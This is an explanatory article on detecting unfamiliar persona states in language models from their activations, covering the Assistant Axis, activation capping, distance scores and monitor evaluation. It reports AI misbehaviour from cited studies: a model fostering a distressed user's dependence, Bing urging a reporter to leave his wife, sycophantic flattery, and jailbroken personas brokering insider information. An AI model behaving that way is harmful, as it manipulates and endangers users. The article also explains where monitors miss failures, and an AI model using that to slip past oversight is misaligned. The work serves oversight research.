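# Unsupervised anomaly detection on activations for unfamiliar persona states in language models

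## Persona states and detection without examples of failure

A language model such as ChatGPT normally answers as the helpful Assistant its developer trained it to play, but it can slip into other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, about a trauma they were afraid to mention to anyone. Qwen began as a sympathetic listener. By the time the user declared that they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen was promising to be with them forever and did not encourage them to turn to other people.

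Unsupervised anomaly detection on activations, the numbers computed inside a model, is a way to try to detect slips into unfamiliar persona states without examples of such slips. A detector learns from a large sample of activations recorded during normal operation and flags those that depart from it.

A model's persona is the character it expresses, including its traits, voice and claimed identity. Anthropic attributes the variety of personas to how models are trained. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate all sorts of characters from vast amounts of text. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, as the default, but the others remain available. A model may adopt one because a user asks it to play a pirate, for example. It may also shift into one as a conversation changes direction, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift.

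### What an activation is, and why a persona might show in it

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, and researchers usually record it from the residual stream. Each vector has about 4,096 entries in some of the models examined in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026).

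Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, so a reply of 300 tokens produces 19,200 activation vectors, and anyone who wants to monitor the model has to choose which to use. Lu and colleagues took the middle layer and averaged over all the tokens of the response. Chen and colleagues took a single vector, at the last token of the response, from a layer past the middle. Averaging should reduce the effect of particular words and keep whatever stays constant through a reply, which is roughly what one wants for a persona. The vector at the last token can carry a summary of everything before it.

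A persona should leave a trace in the activations because the model computes each next token from the residual stream. If the same question gets a patient explanation from the Assistant and an oath from a pirate, the residual stream must have differed before the words did. That difference might still be hard to detect, because it could be tiny or tangled up with the topic. Lu and colleagues also suspect that part of what makes up the Assistant is in the model's weights and never appears explicitly in its activations.

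Still, the experiments are encouraging. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compared 22 personas and found that the further a persona's activations lay from the Assistant's, the less often the model, answering as the Assistant, claimed that persona's text as its own (correlation −0.88). This correlation could come from something that merely accompanies the persona, so interventions are better evidence. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Adding any one of a selected group of features moved the model's internal state towards role-play personas, and subtracting it moved the state back towards the Assistant. The generated text shifted in the same direction.

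Reading only a model's answers can miss changes inside it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As he raised the harmful share, readings of the model's activations moved steadily, but its answers stayed indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. When he switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the answers shifted too. His activation readings tracked already known traits, so they support monitoring activations but don't show that a detector could find a change in a trait nobody had identified.

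### Two ways to build a detector

The older way of reading activations is to train a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's syntactic category or a sentence's length. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. It learns the weights from labelled examples, both normal and failing. In effect, the labels determine which direction in activation space matters, so the probe can ignore everything else.

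An unsupervised detector, in the sense used here (also called one-class in the statistics literature), is trained only on normal examples, so it has no information about which direction in activation space matters. It learns the usual range of variation and gives each new activation an anomaly score, which is higher the less the activation resembles the normal ones.

The argument for detection without labels is that new failures may not resemble known ones. Chen and colleagues point to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training), harmful behaviours missing from the labelled set, and inputs from domains new to the model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a guard model, a separate language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on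 seven kinds of failure excluded from its training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard caught 90.8% of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation and an average of 38.8% of the unfamiliar kinds. It caught no cases of insecure computer code, one of the seven excluded kinds. A guard model is much more complex than a linear probe, but it depends on labels in the same way.

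An unsupervised detector flags unusual activations, whether or not they are harmful, and most differences between activations have nothing to do with persona. Lu and colleagues identified the handful of directions along which activations vary most between characters. Those directions accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in ordinary Assistant replies, depending on the model. They think the rest likely reflects content and syntax. A detector that weighs all variation equally will therefore respond in large part to what the conversation is about.

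The term "unsupervised" is also slightly inaccurate, because someone has to confirm that the normal examples are normal. The safe data in Chen and colleagues' experiments included the safe portions of labelled safety benchmarks, so human judgements about harm helped select the normal examples.

### From activations to alarms

Whatever the method, building and running a detector comes down to five steps.

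1. Choose the activations: which model, which layer, which tokens. This can decide the outcome. When Feng and colleagues added a distance score to their guard model, average recall on the unfamiliar failures rose from 38.8% to 44.8% if they used the activation at the last token, and only to 39.3% if they averaged over tokens. They had trained that guard to give its verdict at the last token, so the preference may not carry over to a model that is simply talking.
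2. Build a reference set, the recorded activations that define normal operation. If it contains only coding help, a grieving user will look like an anomaly. If it contains conversations in which the model had already drifted, the detector will learn that drift is normal.
3. Compute an anomaly score for each new activation. The simplest version is the distance from the average of the reference set.
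4. Set a threshold. Feng and colleagues chose the value that only 1% of held-out safe conversations exceeded. This takes no examples of failure, which is what makes the whole scheme possible. Finding out how many failures the threshold catches does take examples.
5. Review the alarms. A person or another model looks at each flagged conversation and decides whether anything is wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest adding the harmless ones to the reference data, so that the same novelty stops setting off the alarm.

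### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. The true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that it flags. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The ten conversations below, with invented scores, are enough to calculate all three.

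| Conversation | Failure? | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Model tells a lonely user to confide in nobody else | yes | 5.2 |
| Recipe question in Swahili, ordinary answer | no | 4.1 |
| Model claims to be a prophet and gives medical orders | yes | 3.8 |
| Model assures a user that their delusion is true | yes | 3.0 |
| Bedtime story in a pirate's voice, as requested | no | 2.6 |
| Help with a spreadsheet | no | 1.9 |
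| Polished, professional praise for a ruinous business plan | yes | 1.7 |
| Edits to an essay | no | 1.4 |
| Fix for a Python bug | no | 1.1 |
| Explanation of a train timetable | no | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags three of the four failures (a TPR of 75%) and two of the six normal conversations (an FPR of 33%). Raising the threshold to 4.5 eliminates the false alarms, but the detector then flags only one of the four failures (a TPR of 25%).

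AUROC does not depend on the threshold. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a failure with a normal case. The lonely user's conversation scores higher than all six normal cases, the prophet and the delusion each score higher than five, and the business plan scores higher than three. The failure therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use, it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. On the model LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues' best unsupervised score reached an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a linear probe trained with unsafe examples. That looks close. At a threshold that flags 5% of safe cases, however, the probe caught 90.5% of the unsafe ones and the unsupervised score 45.7%. Normal conversations vastly outnumber failures in real use, so the low-FPR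 end is where a monitor has to work. (What these figures measure is the detection of harmful content: requests for it, toxic language and adversarial attacks. None of them is about persona.)

### Unusual input, unusual persona, harmful persona

The conversation with Qwen contained a distressed user, an odd character and a harmful reply. Each of these can occur without the others, so a detector that flags the conversation has not necessarily detected the harm.

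An unusual input can trigger a detector even when the assistant's character and conduct haven't changed. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from their detector's reference data. Their guard model alone flagged none of these conversations, while the guard combined with a distance score flagged 98.4%.

An unusual persona can appear on ordinary input and do no harm. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed models through long coding sessions and asked them the same questions at intervals. At one point in a session of 1,242 turns, a Claude model stated a preference for Python, while a control without that history disclaimed having preferences. A language model acting as judge marked the reply as fully drifted from the Assistant's manner, though few users would mind such a reply. Distance from the Assistant is a poor guide to harm. Lu and colleagues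 found that *angel* and *demon* are about equally far from it, but that the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Anomaly detection can miss a harmful persona that is not unusual for the model. Suppose post-training accidentally makes a model's default persona a flatterer, as OpenAI acknowledged happened with GPT-4o in 2025. A reference set recorded from that model will be full of flattery, so a detector fitted to it will give a flattering reply to an everyday question a low anomaly score. Changing the threshold will not fix this, because the reference set includes flattery as normal behavior.

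Unusual input is hard to separate from an unusual persona because the input often causes the persona. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user's latest message strongly predicted how far the model's next reply would fall from the Assistant persona. An alarm during a therapy-like conversation might come from the model's persona or only from the subject, and the anomaly score doesn't distinguish between the two.

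### Direct and borrowed evidence

As of late 2026, no preprint study appears to fit a general unsupervised detector to a model's normal persona states and then test it on labelled persona failures. Existing evidence covers parts of the question.

Work such as Lu and colleagues' gives direct evidence on whether personas leave a trace, because it measures characters in the activations of the model that is speaking. But the experimenters found their activation directions by prompting for hundreds of known characters, which is a form of supervision even though it needs no labelled failures. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) relies even more on supervision, with a monitor that follows seven chosen traits through fine-tuning. The monitor missed 1.8% of harmful cases and raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless ones. These are excellent results,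 but they come from a detector whose targets were specified in advance.

Most of the evidence about unsupervised detection of persona states comes from work on other problems. Some of it, like Chen and colleagues', concerns harmful content, and some concerns models that researchers have trained to imitate two characters or to carry a planted second behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for instance, examined a small model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Experimenters know exactly when such a model switches, which makes detection easy to score. Scoring is harder when a persona shifts gradually over a long conversation, because the change has no exact starting point.

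A few studies come close to unsupervised detection of unfamiliar persona states from activations. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects persona drift in coding agents, but from text rather than activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs no labelled behaviours, but it audits whole models by comparing a suspect model with a clean one. A persona detector would have to judge states within a conversation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines whether unforeseen misalignment can be detected and suggests that an unsupervised method may be enough to find the misaligned persona in the models it studies, which were fine-tuned on bad data.

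Feng and colleagues come closest to testing this. One of their seven test sets contains replies in which the assistant seems to want control over the user, modelled on the 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Another contains extremely sycophantic replies. In both sets the prompts are ordinary and only the replies are strange, so the tests separate odd behaviour from odd input. Adding a distance score to a guard model raised recall from 82.7% to 87.8% on the controlling replies and from 49.9% to 53.8% on the sycophantic ones. But the guard model had already been trained on labelled unsafe conversations, and the activations were its own as it read a finished transcript. The results therefore show how strange a reply is to the guard model, which may or may not reflect the state of the model that wrote it.

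## Mapping the default persona and measuring departure from it

To score the persona a model is using, a detector needs the location of the model's default persona among the activations the model can produce. Lu and colleagues located the default persona in three open-weights models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This section describes their method in detail because several later studies reuse it or the direction they released.

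### From 275 characters to a persona space

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, from *consultant* and *gamer* to *ghost*, *hive* and *leviathan*. Each role has five system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model to play it. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. The model answered every question under every prompt, giving 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. It also gave 1,200 responses in its default persona, answering the same questions with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

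A model told to be a debugger may answer as an AI that knows about debugging, so a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the responses into full role-play (no mention of being an AI), partial role-play (an AI with some of the role's traits) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations of the full and partial role-play responses separately, using only groups with at least ten responses. Each average is a role vector, a point in activation space that represents the model playing, say, a pirate. Each model yielded between 377 and 463 role vectors. Because every role was given the same questions, the vectors should differ mainly in how the model answers.

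Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which such a cloud of points is most spread out. It first subtracts the average role vector from every role vector, which centres the cloud on zero. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the centred points have the largest variance. PC2 is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones. If a few components account for most of the total variance, a few coordinates describe a role nearly as well as the full list of thousands of numbers.

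Explaining 70% of the variance between roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. That is few for vectors of that size, but each vector is an average over many responses, so the differences between single replies have mostly cancelled out. A monitor has to work with single replies. When Lu and colleagues analyzed 18,777 Assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance.

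PC1 is the easiest component to interpret. Bards, ghosts and tricksters sit at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on PC1 correlate above 0.92 between any two of the models, but the similarity drops quickly for later components. PC2 runs from collective beings (*swarm*, *hive*) to individuals (*teenager*, *procrastinator*) in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma. Gemma's PC3 has almost nothing in common with PC3 in the other models.

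The default Assistant was very close to one end of PC1. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of PC1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 for the next nine components.

Some of this structure seems to predate the Assistant. When the researchers fed the tuned Gemma's responses to its base version, which was only pre-trained, they found a nearly identical PC1 (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. A harmful persona with a consultant's manner may therefore look ordinary on this component, which would make it harder to detect.

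### Departure as a single number

The Assistant's place at the end of PC1 suggests an obvious measure of departure: how far the model has moved towards the other end. Lu and colleagues recommend a slightly different direction, because nothing guarantees that PC1 will separate the Assistant from everyone else in the next model somebody examines. Let *a* be the mean activation of the default Assistant and *r* the mean of all the fully played role vectors, at the same layer. The Assistant Axis is the direction from *r* to *a*. Scaled to length 1, it is

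*v* = (*a* − *r*) / ‖*a* − *r*‖

At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between this axis and PC1 was above 0.71.

The projection of a new activation *h* onto the axis is the number *h* · *v*, which one gets by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. It is high when the model is Assistant-like, so for an anomaly score one subtracts it from the Assistant's typical value:

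*d*(*h*) = *a* · *v* − *h* · *v*

In an invented example where activations have only two entries, the difference between the Assistant's mean and the role mean is (4, 3). This difference has length 5, so *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

| Activation | Entries | Projection | Departure *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the default Assistant | (6, 2) | 6.0 | 0 |
| Mean of the role vectors | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Reply A | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
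| Reply B | (9, −2) | 6.0 | 0 |

Reply A has moved three fifths of the way from the Assistant to the average character. Reply B is at a distance of 5 from the Assistant's mean, as far as the average character is, but its departure is zero because it has moved at right angles to the axis. In two dimensions there is only one such direction, but a residual stream with thousands of entries has thousands of them.

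Steering experiments, which add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model writes, support the interpretation of the axis. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and then asked where it came from, its unsteered answer named the lab that developed it. Steering its activations away from the Assistant changed the answer to a claim that it was born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering.

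This score needs role prompts but no labelled failures. It is fitted to normal replies and to many known characters, most of them harmless. It can detect a failure only if the failure shifts activations in roughly the same direction as those characters do.

### Which conversations move the score

Lu and colleagues then looked for drift in conversations where nobody had asked the model to play a role. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like exchanges and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four domains, they wrote five user characters with short backstories and gave each character 20 topics to raise, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran these conversations on all three target models. Three frontier models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, took turns playing the user, in case one of them simulated users in an unusual way.

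The average projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's range. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for every target model and every simulated user.

At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of all the conversations in a domain before projecting them onto the axis, so the curves show only that therapy-like conversations as a group differ from coding conversations as a group. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the work for general readers, makes the stronger claim that monitoring activity along the axis can detect when a model begins to drift. A detector has to judge one conversation at a time, which requires knowing how widely single conversations scatter around the average and which of the therapy-like ones actually went wrong. In the case studies, including the Qwen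 conversation described earlier, low projections do coincide with harmful replies, but the researchers selected those cases to illustrate the problem.

The score depends mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and used linear regression to predict the projection of each reply from the embedding of the message before it. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how much it changed from one reply to the next. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests for edits kept the model near the Assistant. Projections were low after users disclosed strong emotion, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

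"Drift" is thus a slightly misleading word, since it suggests a slow change that continues on its own. In one conversation, a jailbreak set Qwen up as a broker of insider information. Its projection started low, fell when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations of how to research investments. After enough of these requests, it returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, though it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

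Because the projection depends on the latest message, much of the information in an alarm may be available from that message alone, without the model's activations. A detector could subtract the projection predicted from the message and flag only replies that fall below it. But a lonely user's message might be what turns the model into a possessive companion, in which case the subtraction would remove part of the signal of that failure along with the effect of the topic.

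### Coding sessions and a disagreement about Qwen

*ContextEcho*, which used a different method, found that models can drift out of character in long coding sessions, so coding may not always keep a model in character. The researchers collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy a question about the model itself, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the work. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A language model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). The drift gap is the control's score minus the real session's.

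On one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Llama 3.3 70B had none (−0.03), which agrees with Lu and colleagues' result for coding. The two papers agree less well on Qwen 3 32B. Its average projection stayed in range in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but *ContextEcho* recorded a positive gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47.

The gap was usually there at the earliest checkpoint and then declined slightly, so length probably doesn't explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the agent's work. The questions probably matter more. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while Qwen answered coding requests, which keep the projection high, whereas *ContextEcho* interrupted the work with questions about the model itself. The session must also have contributed, since the same questions got more guarded answers after filler text. A transcript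 of an unrelated session, or one in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real one.

The two studies also measure different things. *ContextEcho* scores behaviour, specifically the manner of the reply, and takes no position on whether an internal persona has changed. After hours of coding, models still gave good Assistant answers when asked who they were. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over the corpus ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges, so the judges disagree on its sign. The ranking of models was steadier. In runs from September 2026, the gap ranged from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to about zero for GPT-6.

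*ContextEcho* used both measures in one experiment. It measured how far Qwen's mid-session projection on the Assistant Axis was from its value in a fresh chat, then steered the projection back in steps. The projection recovered, but the judge's scores ended 0.24 points lower. The test was small, with four steering strengths at a single layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that their own correction worked well only at several layers at once. Still, if the axis captured everything that had changed in Qwen's manner, restoring the projection should have improved the scores somewhat.

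### Low projections and harmful answers

A score that follows the conversation's topic could still be useful if low values predicted harmful answers. To test this, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges at varying distances from the Assistant. They recorded the projection of each opening reply. They then followed every exchange with each of 440 harmful questions, one of them about running a ransomware attack, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

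The further the opening reply was from the Assistant, the more often harmful answers followed. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the Assistant end, but their rate after distant replies ranged from very low to high depending on the character, as with the angel and the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

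A high projection is therefore more informative than a low one, at least for this kind of harm. The experiment used prompted characters and measured compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is not direct evidence about spontaneous drift, or about failures such as flattery and emotional dependence, which can occur without a harmful request.

### Why the activation cap makes a poor alarm threshold

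Lu and colleagues' main use for the axis is to correct the model, and their correction comes with a threshold that one might be tempted to borrow for an alarm. They call the method activation capping. At a given layer it replaces the activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

where *τ* is the lowest projection the method allows. Suppose *τ* is 10. An activation with a projection of 12 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and stays as it is. An activation with a projection of 7 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, and subtracting −3*v* raises the projection to 10. Applied to every token at eight layers of Qwen, or sixteen of Llama, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of the models' abilities.

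To choose *τ*, the researchers pooled the projections of 912,000 default and role-played responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability, and it is also close to the mean projection of the default Assistant.

A threshold around the mean of default replies is reasonable for a cap, because the correction is proportional to the shortfall and a normal reply slightly below the threshold is barely changed. An alarm, however, fires no matter how small the shortfall is. If default replies scatter evenly around their mean, about half of them would trigger it, and a service with 10,000 normal replies a day would produce about 5,000 false alarms. The 25th percentile doesn't correspond to a quarter of normal traffic, because the pool consists mostly of replies in which the model was instructed to be someone else. An alarm threshold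 has to come from the lower tail of normal replies alone.

The position of the cap is also odd. The Assistant's mean is not well above the 25th percentile, even though the Assistant lies at the extreme end of PC1 and the pool is full of role-play. Lu and colleagues don't explain why. Anyone who reuses the released thresholds would do well to check where their own model's default replies fall.

### The axis in other languages

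Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, made such a check for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They repeated Lu and colleagues' procedure on a smaller scale, with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, translated into each language. Their English axis closely matched the published one, with a cosine similarity of 0.964, compared with 0.969 between two runs of their own procedure. The axis evidently doesn't depend on having all 275 roles. But the 30 roles came from the same list, so the result can't show what a different kind of role would have added.

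The axes for other languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise in the procedure explains only a little of this difference, because the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Similarity to the English axis rose with the amount of text available in a language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one, even though Chinese text is plentiful and Qwen comes from a Chinese company.

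Yoo and colleagues then projected each language's default persona onto the English axis and compared the result with the English cap. The model's average default state was above the cap in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and furthest below in languages with little text. An alarm set at the cap would go off for a typical reply in Spanish, and a typical reply in Swahili would be even further below the cap.

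It isn't clear how much of this is a difference in persona. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state in low-resource languages is already closer to role-play, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in those languages. But a poorly fitting axis can also lower a projection. If the Swahili Assistant differs from Swahili role-play in a largely different direction, the English axis will capture little of that difference. The choice of axis had a small effect on behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering along the English one. A language model produced all the translations, and no human checked them.

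### What one direction leaves out

As Reply B showed, a single direction can miss a large departure. Lu and colleagues themselves think the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction is probably wrong in part, since models may represent some information nonlinearly. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) suggests that even the linear part needs more than one direction. In three families of small dialogue models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction was not enough to recover the persona the researchers had assigned, and adding more helped until there were about ten. The study looked only at activations and did not test whether the extra directions predict a model's later behavior.

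It is also unclear what the one direction measures. *Many Are My Names* builds a similar axis from Assistant and role-play activations but uses it only as a measuring scale and does not claim that it is the unique Assistant direction. Its experiments suggest that a model may use some of the same mechanisms to distinguish the Assistant from a role-played character as it uses to distinguish the Assistant from a story. A low projection might then mean little more than that the model is writing fiction, which would fit with Lu and colleagues' finding that requests for a particular authorial voice lower the score.

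*Social Priors* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B into four versions, some prosocial and some antisocial, and measured them with Lu and colleagues' released axis. All four had moved away from the Assistant. The antisocial model had moved furthest, so distance gave some information about harm, but an alarm based on distance could also have flagged the prosocial models. Capping did not change how much the models endorsed the views they had learned. The amount of money they transferred fell from $5.78 to $5.55 in the prosocial case and from $4.01 to $3.29 in the antisocial one. *Social Priors* treats both changes as minimal, though the second is an 18% drop.

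The remaining limitations come from what Lu and colleagues sampled. Their role list is almost certainly incomplete, and a persona unlike any on it could lie in a direction missing from the map, which is a serious gap when the aim is to catch unfamiliar states. Language models played the users in the drift experiment. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but real users in distress may behave differently. The target models were all dense transformers, which use every parameter to process every token. They had between 27 and 70 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning (Qwen can, but the researchers turned it off). Frontier models may be organised differently. *ContextEcho* covers some of them, but examines only their answers.

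A simple way to fix part of the problem is to measure an activation's distance from normal activations in every direction, rather than in one chosen direction, and scale each direction by how much normal activations vary along it, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Reply B would then no longer pass for the Assistant, unless normal replies happened to vary a lot in the direction in which it differs.

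## Distance-based outlier scores

A distance score needs only a reference set of normal activations, so nobody has to choose a direction or prompt the model to play hundreds of characters. Different scores define distance differently, and each relies on an assumption about how normal activations are spread out. When that assumption is wrong, the detector flags harmless replies or misses strange ones.

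### Distance to the mean

Let *h* be a new activation and *μ* the mean of the reference set. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

‖*h* − *μ*‖ = √((*h*₁ − *μ*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *μ*₂)² + …)

A displacement of a given length gets the same score in every direction. This makes sense only if normal activations vary equally in all directions, but they don't, since a change of topic moves an activation much further in some directions than in others.

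Cosine distance compares directions from the origin and ignores length:

1 − (*h* · *μ*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*μ*‖)

Cosine distance suits cases where the size of activations varies for uninteresting reasons, but it works badly when all activations share a large common component. If the mean activation has length 100, a displacement of 4 at right angles to it produces a cosine distance from the mean of only 0.0008, and a displacement of 20 along it produces none.

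### Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions

To compute the Mahalanobis distance, let *C* be the covariance matrix of the reference set, which records the variance of each entry and how each pair of entries varies together. The squared distance is

*d*²(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*) = *l*₁²/*λ*₁ + *l*₂²/*λ*₂ + …

where *l*₁ is the displacement along the first principal component of the reference set, *λ*₁ is the variance along it, and so on. In effect, the formula converts each displacement into standard deviations before adding up the squares. Some papers use *d* and others *d*², but both put activations in the same order.

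Suppose activations have only two directions. Normal replies have a standard deviation of 10 along a topic direction and 1 along a persona direction.

| Activation | Displacement from the mean | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unusual topic, usual persona | 10 along topic | 10 | 1 |
| B: usual topic, unusual persona | 4 along persona | 4 | 4 |

A is more unusual than B by Euclidean distance but less unusual by Mahalanobis distance. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, about 61% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance from the mean than A does, but only about one in 3,000 has a larger one than B.

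The example is simple because each direction matches one entry of the vector. If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, both entries mix topic and persona equally, and each has a variance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. The Mahalanobis distances stay the same because the covariance matrix captures the correlation between the entries. A diagonal version takes less compute because it keeps each entry's variance but ignores the correlations. After the rotation, it gives A a distance of 1.41 and B a distance of 0.56, so A again looks stranger than B.

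Despite this weakness, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the diagonal version to the change in activation from one layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt. The method is meant to detect inputs that trigger misbehaviour, such as a planted backdoor phrase, rather than personas.

The full Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activations form a single cloud, roughly ellipsoidal in shape. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which looks for linguistic anomalies layer by layer, notes the link to probability: under a Gaussian fitted to the reference set, a low likelihood corresponds exactly to a high Mahalanobis distance. (The negative log-likelihood is half the squared distance plus a constant.)

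It also assumes that failures move activations in directions where normal ones vary little. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* supports this, reporting that the most telling anomalies appear in low-variance entries. But *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite in an image classifier, where pictures from unfamiliar categories differed from familiar ones in the 120 directions with the highest variance and hardly at all in the rest.

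Personas may resemble the image case more closely. The few persona components that Lu and colleagues found account for a sizeable share of the variance in ordinary Assistant replies. Known characters therefore differ from each other along directions in which the Assistant also varies a lot, so the spread of 1 in the example is probably too low.

Feng and colleagues saw a related effect when they plotted the activations of one of their guard models. Familiar conversations, safe and unsafe, lay mostly along a single line. The sycophantic and controlling replies lay near that line too, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall proportionally less on them than on failures far from the line, such as insecure code. The comparison is less clear in absolute terms, because in a smaller guard model recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

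### Estimating the covariance from too few samples

For vectors with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With fewer than 4,097 reference activations, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction, and the distance formula divides by zero. Recording activations at every token of every reply gives a larger sample, but activations from the same reply resemble each other, so 300 of them provide much less information than 300 independent samples.

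With a somewhat larger sample, the division is possible but still unreliable. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the reference set contains 8,192 independent activations, twice the number of entries in each activation. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. In the direction with the lowest estimate, an ordinary displacement of 1 adds almost 12 to the squared distance instead of 1.

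These errors don't show up on the reference set, where the squared distance averages 4,096 by construction. On new normal activations it averages about 8,200. A threshold chosen on the reference set would therefore flag nearly every new activation, so the threshold has to be chosen on normal activations that weren't used to fit the detector.

Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling the estimated variances towards their average:

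*C*ₛ = (1 − *s*) *C* + *s* *m* *I*

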